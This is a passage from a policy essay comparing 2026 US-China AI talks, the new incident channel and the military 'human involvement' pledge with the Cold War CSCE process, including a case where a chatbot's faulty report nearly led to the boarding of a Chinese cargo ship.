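Biden's successor, Donald Trump, met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. They signed nothing on AI, as Stan (2026) points out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. But they agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Their negotiators discussed AI again in September, during trade consultations that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. At the end of that month, after Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced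 a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", the name Trump prefers. The governments therefore had a crisis channel on paper four months after agreeing to talk, compared with eight and a half years for the CSCE.

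Few details of the channel are public so far. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in early November that the two sides would share testing methods and warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that there was no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

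Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The next day, Bessent announced that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his remarks but doesn't mention any separate session of the new dialogue, which was due that month. More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the military promise would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

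So far these talks have produced statements, and the clearest change of conduct that month was a move away from cooperation. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but no settlement of the chip dispute.

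The CSCE would have done badly on the same test. December 2026 is 37 months after Bletchley. In August 1976, 37 months after the CSCE opened in Helsinki, it had a signed text that communist governments were ignoring and a small monitoring group in Moscow whose leading members would soon be in prison. But the talks on troop cuts in Central Europe looked just as unproductive in 1976, and they never produced anything. A poor first three years is therefore weak evidence of whether a forum will eventually achieve something.

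### The Chinese cargo ship

An incident in the spring of 2026 suggests that the Shenzhen promise is too weak to prevent the accidents people worry about. During the war with Iran, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were gathering to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it unsound. CNN revealed the incident in September, citing four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks, retells the story.

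Humans made every decision in this case. One person asked for the report, others believed it, and officers ordered the operation. The United States could have boarded the ship and still kept the promise as Bessent describes it. An incident channel would have helped before the boarding only if the Americans had used it to ask Beijing about the cargo, and no commander planning a surprise boarding wants to do that. The channel might have been more useful afterwards, to explain the mistake before China retaliated.

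At most, the CNN story sped up the two governments' work on the channel. They had agreed in May to talk about AI safety, and neither has linked the channel to the ship. Huxiu hints that the story led to the channel. CNN published the story on 18 September, negotiators met for eight hours on the 20th, and China published the agreement on the 26th.

### Is any AI power where the Soviet Union was?

The CSCE's results depended heavily on a government that was losing an expensive competition and on a leader who wanted to end it. No AI power is in that position. American officials think they are winning. Bessent wants American companies to keep their technological lead, and he believes China is probably many years behind in chips.

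Many people in China think their country has nearly caught up with America in AI. Huxiu cites figures from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the best American model 39 points above the best Chinese one on a leaderboard of users' preferences. A lead of that size implies that users would prefer the American model in only about 55 per cent of direct comparisons. Huxiu calls the gap 2.7 per cent, but that percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero.

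Each government can therefore believe that another year of effort will be worthwhile. Soviet leaders knew about their slowdown for some twenty years before making large cuts. If Patel is right, neither AI power has time to go through anything similar.

Xi looks more willing than Trump to restrain AI. At the White House in September, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They took the same positions in Shenzhen, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But a country that is behind has an interest in rules that would slow the country ahead. Soviet diplomats also proposed sweeping promises for decades while refusing inspection. Calling for safeguards at a summit is a much smaller concession than letting inspectors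 in, as Gorbachev did.

Fear can also make a leader change course from a position of strength, as it partly did when Reagan softened his tone after Able Archer. A serious AI accident could have a similar effect on a president who thinks he is winning. But Reagan's new tone achieved little until a Soviet leader responded to it, so an accident would probably have to frighten both governments.

Western diplomats in the CSCE also had something to trade. At Madrid they got promises on divided families because Soviet leaders wanted a disarmament conference. Access to advanced chips would be the obvious equivalent for AI, but the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept export controls off the agenda in September. That makes the talks easier to hold but removes the best means of getting a concession. Chips may also be worth less in a bargain than Americans assume. Washington licenses one older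 Nvidia chip, the H200, for sale to China, but Bessent admits that Chinese companies have ordered few because they are trying to build their own.

### Companies as parties

Gorbachev could order his army to admit inspectors, but American AI companies are private, and they compete with one another and with Chinese companies. Their executives are close to the talks but not parties to them. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, was expected at the state dinner for Xi. If two governments agree on a limit the companies dislike, the companies can lobby against it, interpret it narrowly or move some of their work to another country.

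The Seoul commitments are the main exception, because the companies signed them themselves. Each company sets its own limits, judges whether it has kept to them, and can rewrite its framework when it likes, whereas no CSCE government could rewrite the Final Act on its own.

Private ownership is less of an obstacle than it may seem. The American government can impose a limit on American companies by passing a law, and it already tells Nvidia which chips it may sell and to whom. The Chinese government has at least as much power over its own companies. The harder problem is that neither government wants to slow its companies while the other's carry on. The Trump administration has opposed most proposals to slow American companies at all.

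Marshal Akhromeev's announcement at Stockholm committed the Soviet army to inspection, and companies could play a similar part. A government's promise about AI would be more believable if the heads of its leading companies had publicly accepted the same terms.

### What an inspector could see

Stockholm inspectors were looking for thousands of soldiers or hundreds of tanks in open country. Large data centres are also difficult to hide, and inspectors could count the chips inside them. They would find it much harder to tell whether those chips were being used to train a more powerful model or to answer customers' questions. Companies can also train models on rented machines in a third country, which makes this harder still.

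Some limits would be nearly impossible to check. Christiano wants companies to pause progress on the algorithms behind the most advanced models until they have better security and better ways to control AI. A new algorithm may be only a few pages of code, and a company could develop it on machines it already uses for other purposes, so inspectors would have to rely on employees willing to talk. The promise about military decisions has the same weakness, because a foreign government cannot see whether an officer considered a target carefully or approved it in two seconds.

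The early CSCE is a discouraging precedent for promises like these. The 1975 rules on manoeuvres, which nobody had a right to check, did almost nothing to restrain the Soviet Union over Poland in 1981. The human-rights promises also lacked formal inspection, but they worked better because the people whose rights were at stake could report violations.

### Who could play the part of the monitors

AI campaigners have already tried the Helsinki method at least once. In August 2025 *Time* reported that 60 British legislators had signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and published details of its safety testing only weeks later. The company replied that it was keeping its promises.

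As in Moscow and Washington in the 1970s, this case had a non-binding text, campaigners who quoted it and politicians who took up the complaint. This took fifteen months from the Seoul summit, while Orlov's group formed nine months after the Helsinki Final Act was signed. The AI summits lack only a regular review at which signatories must answer for what they have done, which the Helsinki network had in the follow-up meetings at Belgrade and Madrid.

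METR's months inside Anthropic are another possible model. Its staff learned far more about the company than Orlov could about the KGB, but only because Anthropic let them in, and it could refuse next time. People with inside knowledge can also go to the press, as CNN's four sources on the cargo ship evidently did.

In China, anyone who published complaints about AI companies or the army would run risks similar to Orlov's, so private monitoring would mostly affect American and British companies. In the 1970s, by contrast, campaigners in open societies publicised the abuses of closed ones, which made it easy for Congress to support them. An American politician who thinks the country is in a race with China has less reason to support groups that can slow American companies but not Chinese ones.

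### A text in the drawer, or an excuse

Supporters of these forums can point to the summer of 1986, when Gorbachev wanted an agreement and the Stockholm Conference already had an outline text. Negotiators could do most of the work on the text before anyone in Moscow was willing to accept inspection. AI needs the same sort of work. The American and Chinese governments do not yet use the same name for the technology, and Trump and Xi apparently discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without going into what it means. Officials could usefully spend a year working out what counts as an incident or as human involvement, whatever their leaders think of regulation.

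Governments can also use talks to learn what the other side is doing. Former American officials told Chow that the AI dialogue would give Washington valuable insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, who thinks regular meetings of officials could make relations more durable than the leaders' personal friendship can. The article also reports that the September summit produced no major breakthrough.

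The case against the forums is that they are too slow and give governments and companies an excuse to keep racing. A government can point to its dialogue when critics demand limits, and a company can point to its framework when legislators propose a law. The Soviet Union began deploying SS-20 missiles in 1976 and invaded Afghanistan in 1979 despite the CSCE. In the same week of November 2026, Washington tightened its chip controls and agreed to "minimum guardrails".

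The charge that a forum is slow is fair. The charge that it gives cover applies more to companies than to the American government. Trump publicly rejects global regulation and Bessent openly wants to stay ahead, so a forum would have little to hide for them. A company that describes itself as cautious gains more from signing a voluntary text, particularly if signing helps persuade legislators to leave it alone. A forum does real harm when it replaces a faster measure that would otherwise have passed, but few such measures seem to be available internationally under the present American government.

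Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about nearly everything to do with timing, and Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. But according to Patel, they agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may one day need a global treaty on superintelligence. Regular talks are an easy way to start and would be worth having under either forecast.

Patel forecasts that a forum that exists today could realistically deliver a working alert channel by 2030, some agreed definitions, and texts precise enough for campaigners to quote. Inspecting data centres or limiting development would require the American and Chinese leaders to want it, and nothing in the CSCE's history suggests that a forum can make them want it. Reagan and Gorbachev finished the INF Treaty within ten months of the Politburo's change of position. If Trump and Xi similarly changed their positions, they would have enough opportunities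 to act, since they have already met three times in 2026 and are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

A forum's chances improve a good deal if Erdil is right, because there would be more time for leaders to change. The CSCE outlasted Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko before a Soviet leader agreed to inspection. The United States will hold presidential elections in 2028, 2032 and 2036, but only the first falls before 2030. China may well have a new leader by 2040.
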